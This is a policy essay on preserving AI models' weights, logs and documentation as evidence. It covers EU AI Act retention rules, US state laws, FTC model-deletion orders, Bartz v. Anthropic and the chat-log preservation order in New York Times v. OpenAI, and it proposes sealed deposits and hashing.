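Under Article 18 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider must keep certain records for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These are the technical documentation, the records of its quality-management system, the EU declaration of conformity, and any decisions by the outside bodies that assess some systems. If a system retires after nine years in use, the provider may have to keep these records for only one more year.

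Article 18 requires the provider to keep these documents for national authorities, but it doesn't give historians or rejected job applicants a right to see them. Each EU country must decide how the documents will remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes, so the protection will depend on what each country arranges. Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights has no such backup.

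The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. It covers the five components of an archive unevenly.

| Component | What Annex IV requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing | The weights |
| Documentation | Purpose, design choices, limitations, changes over the system's life, and a description of the training data | The training data |
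| Evaluation traces | Test methods, test logs, and dated and signed reports | What each log must record |
| Runtime | Software versions and a description of the intended hardware | A working copy of the software |
| Provenance logs | Provider's name, the version and its relation to earlier ones | Hashes and a custody log |

The Act does not automatically require a provider to keep the weights or a working runtime after it retires a system. The test logs are the most useful item on the list, because few companies publish theirs. The history of changes would also have helped with GPT-4o if the high-risk rules had covered that model. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, so their files may contain less detail.

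### Six months of logs

High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically while in use. According to Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the Act does not specify which fields a log must contain, so a log might show that a hiring tool scored someone on a certain day without preserving that person's job application.

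Article 19 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If applicants have several years to challenge a decision, the provider of a hiring tool would find it hard to argue that six months suits the tool's purpose. But the Act lets the provider decide first, and the logs may no longer exist by the time an authority disagrees.

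### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025, and makers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the maker to document how it trained and tested the model, keep the documentation up to date, and supply it to the authorities on request. It sets no retention period. Annex XI, which lists the minimum contents, includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, but not the parameters themselves.

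A maker that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence is exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses "systemic risks", a category for the most capable models. An inspector may then have the weights but very little official documentation, while for a retired high-risk system the inspector could easily have the documentation without the weights.

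The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the missing retention period for companies that sign it. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits them to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also protect the records from unintended changes, according to the law firm Freshfields. These records are close to the change history that a good archive needs. But the Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

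The Code's form, reproduced in Dastra's *Model Documentation Form*, has an entry called "model authenticity" for evidence of where the model came from. The suggested evidence is a hash for a downloadable model and a web address for a hosted one. A web address identifies the service but, like the name "GPT-4o", does not identify the weights behind it.

### When the AI Office can order more

The Omnibus also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI companies. The Office can order a company to provide access to an AI system and to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order could probably cover weights, since they are data in the ordinary sense of the word, although the text does not mention them.

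This power is the nearest thing in the Act to a duty to keep a model, but it mainly covers systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office also has to act while the weights still exist, so a provider that retires a system without attracting attention can delete them first.

### A hiring tool withdrawn in 2031

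Suppose a company puts a tool for ranking job applicants on the EU market on 10 January 2028 and withdraws it on 30 June 2031. In March 2034 a rejected applicant claims that the tool discriminated against women. Nobody has sued or issued a retention order before then.

| Material | Position in March 2034 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test logs | Must exist | Ten years end on 10 January 2038 |
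| Quality-management records and declaration of conformity | Must exist | Same period |
| Logs of individual rankings | May be gone | For the last day of use, the six-month minimum ended in December 2031 |
| Weights and runtime | May be gone | No duty to keep them after withdrawal |
| Training data | May be gone | No duty to keep it after withdrawal |
| Sensitive personal data used to correct bias | Should be gone | The provider must delete it once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends |

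The tool falls under Annex III, so the rules already covered it in January 2028. They would not yet have covered AI in a medical device launched on the same day, because they apply to Annex I systems only from August 2028.

In 2034, an authority could compare the company's claims about fairness with the test logs. If those logs did not break down the results by sex, the authority could not run the missing test without the model file. Lighthouse Reports could change the sex in each Rotterdam record and score it again only because it had the model file.

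Article 4a of the amended Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, which include deleting the data. Deletion protects the people in the data, but it also prevents a later inspector from repeating the provider's test on the same records. The provider should therefore save the grouped results and the code that produced them before deleting the data.

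If the AI Office supervised this tool, it could still fine the provider. The time limit is five years from the end of an infringement, so if the infringement continued until the tool was withdrawn, the Office could normally impose a fine until June 2036. The provider could therefore be fined for a fault that only the missing weights would reveal.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models. They may remove trade secrets and security details from the published text, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. This requirement does not cover the model itself.

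New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. That suits an archive better than the EU's period because the five years would start when use ended. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the law close to California's, and a five-year rule for redacted text appears to have replaced the longer one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires developers to keep the weights.

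### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. One of the first was Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' face data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

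The FTC orders companies to delete models because a company that deleted only the data would keep most of what it had gained. That is a good reason to take the model away from the company, but it does not require destroying every copy.

In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of colour. The settlement required the company to delete the images and the models developed from them. Once such a model is deleted, nobody can measure how often it would confuse faces in a new set of photographs. The FTC could require companies to test a model before deleting it and deposit the full traces, without personal images, with an archive. The company would gain nothing from the traces, and researchers would still have some evidence of how the model behaved.

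### The pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over books Anthropic had collected to train its models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies.

Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, within 30 days of final judgment, unless another legal duty required it to keep them. The settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy any models.

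The authors have a strong case for destruction, because an archive of the files would be another pirate library if anyone could read it. But the public list of books covered by the settlement can't replace the files. It includes only books that met certain conditions, such as timely copyright registration, and has far fewer entries than there were files. A historian could use it to confirm that a particular novel was in the collection, but not that a book was absent.

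### Storage limits in European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. The AI Act does not override this, because under its amended Article 2 data-protection law continues to apply. A provider can keep the documents covered by Article 18 because the law requires it to, but it would need another justification for keeping every job application for future historians.

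The GDPR allows personal data to be stored for longer for archiving in the public interest and for scientific or historical research, if the holder protects the people concerned. A national archive could rely on this more easily than a company, especially one that also wanted to train its next model on the data.

It is less clear when these limits apply to weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it counts as anonymous depends partly on the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it. The Board also accepted that a regulator might order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model. An archive holding a model that can reproduce people's private details may therefore have to protect the weights as carefully as the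 training data.

### The preservation order in New York Times v. OpenAI

Courts can also stop deletion. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023 over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The news organisations feared that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats, which would make the remaining chats misleading as evidence. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise customers and customers whose contracts ruled out any storage, but not ordinary users. District Judge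 Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

The two sides later agreed to end the general duty, and Judge Wang approved the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for chats from 26 September onwards, a little over four months after the order. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified.

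The dispute then moved to who could see the saved logs. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the news organisations asked for 120 million logs and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang refused this proposal in November, and Judge Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. Chats without any copied articles were also relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT competed with the newspapers more generally. An archivist has the same reason to keep a random sample of logs, since logs chosen to answer one question may be useless for another.

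Judge Stein called users' interest in privacy "sincere" but found three protections sufficient. OpenAI had reduced the sample from tens of billions of logs, it would remove identifying information, and a court order restricted what the parties could do with the chats. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. They had, but many who deleted a chat must have expected it to disappear. As with the Rotterdam records, removing names may not be enough to hide who the people are.

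By the summer of 2026, the news organisations were seeking sanctions against OpenAI. They accused it of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. Moreno (2026) reported on 14 August, in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, that the sanctions could prevent the company from relying on the 20-million-chat sample.

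The US government sided with OpenAI on the main copyright question, according to *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that on 2 November the publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

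The 2025 order was about logs, but US companies generally have to preserve any relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. So OpenAI probably has to keep the versions of GPT-4o involved in the lawsuits over users' mental health, including the one from April 2025 if a claimant used it. The duty ends with the litigation, and OpenAI could then delete those versions.

### Ways to keep evidence and limit the harm

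A sealed deposit would suit many of the FTC's cases. The company would give an encrypted copy of the model to an independent archive and delete its own, and only a court or regulator could have the deposit opened. The company could no longer profit from the model, but an investigator could still test it. This would not satisfy someone who wants their face removed from every copy, so a deposit is easier to defend for a model that reveals little about individuals than for the original photographs. The FTC would also have to allow the deposit in its order.

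Anthropic could hash each pirated book before destroying it and deposit the list of hashes. An archive can do the same for any training text it cannot keep. OpenAI could also give each user a copy of a conversation and keep only its hash, so that the user could later prove the copy was genuine. To stop outsiders from guessing short messages, OpenAI would have to add a long random number before computing the hash and give that number to the user. If the user lost the copy, OpenAI could not recover the conversation from the hash.

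A court that needs logs can limit how many must be kept and for how long. In the *Times* case, the court could have ordered OpenAI to set aside a random sample of chats each day, before users could delete any, and to destroy the sample on a fixed date unless the court renewed the order. This would have answered the newspapers' concern about selective deletion and left most deleted chats deleted. A small sample may miss rare faults, however.

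The obvious period for keeping weights is the ten years that Article 18 already sets for documents. At the storage prices assumed earlier, storing three copies of a trillion-parameter model for ten years would cost $14,400, and most hiring tools are much smaller. The EU could add the weights and a working runtime to Article 18 without burdening providers much, though they would have to protect the files from theft and deal with any personal data the model had memorised.

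Inspectors can also examine material without taking it away. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives authorities full access to the documentation and datasets used to develop a high-risk system, including remote access where appropriate, but they can't examine a dataset the provider has already deleted. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient.

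The company also still controls the computers, which caused trouble in the *Times* case. OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines it provided. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the experts' search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, so the experts had to redo a lot of work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. Inspectors should be able to save their searches and results on storage that the company cannot alter, and a court or archive should check that no protected text leaves with them.
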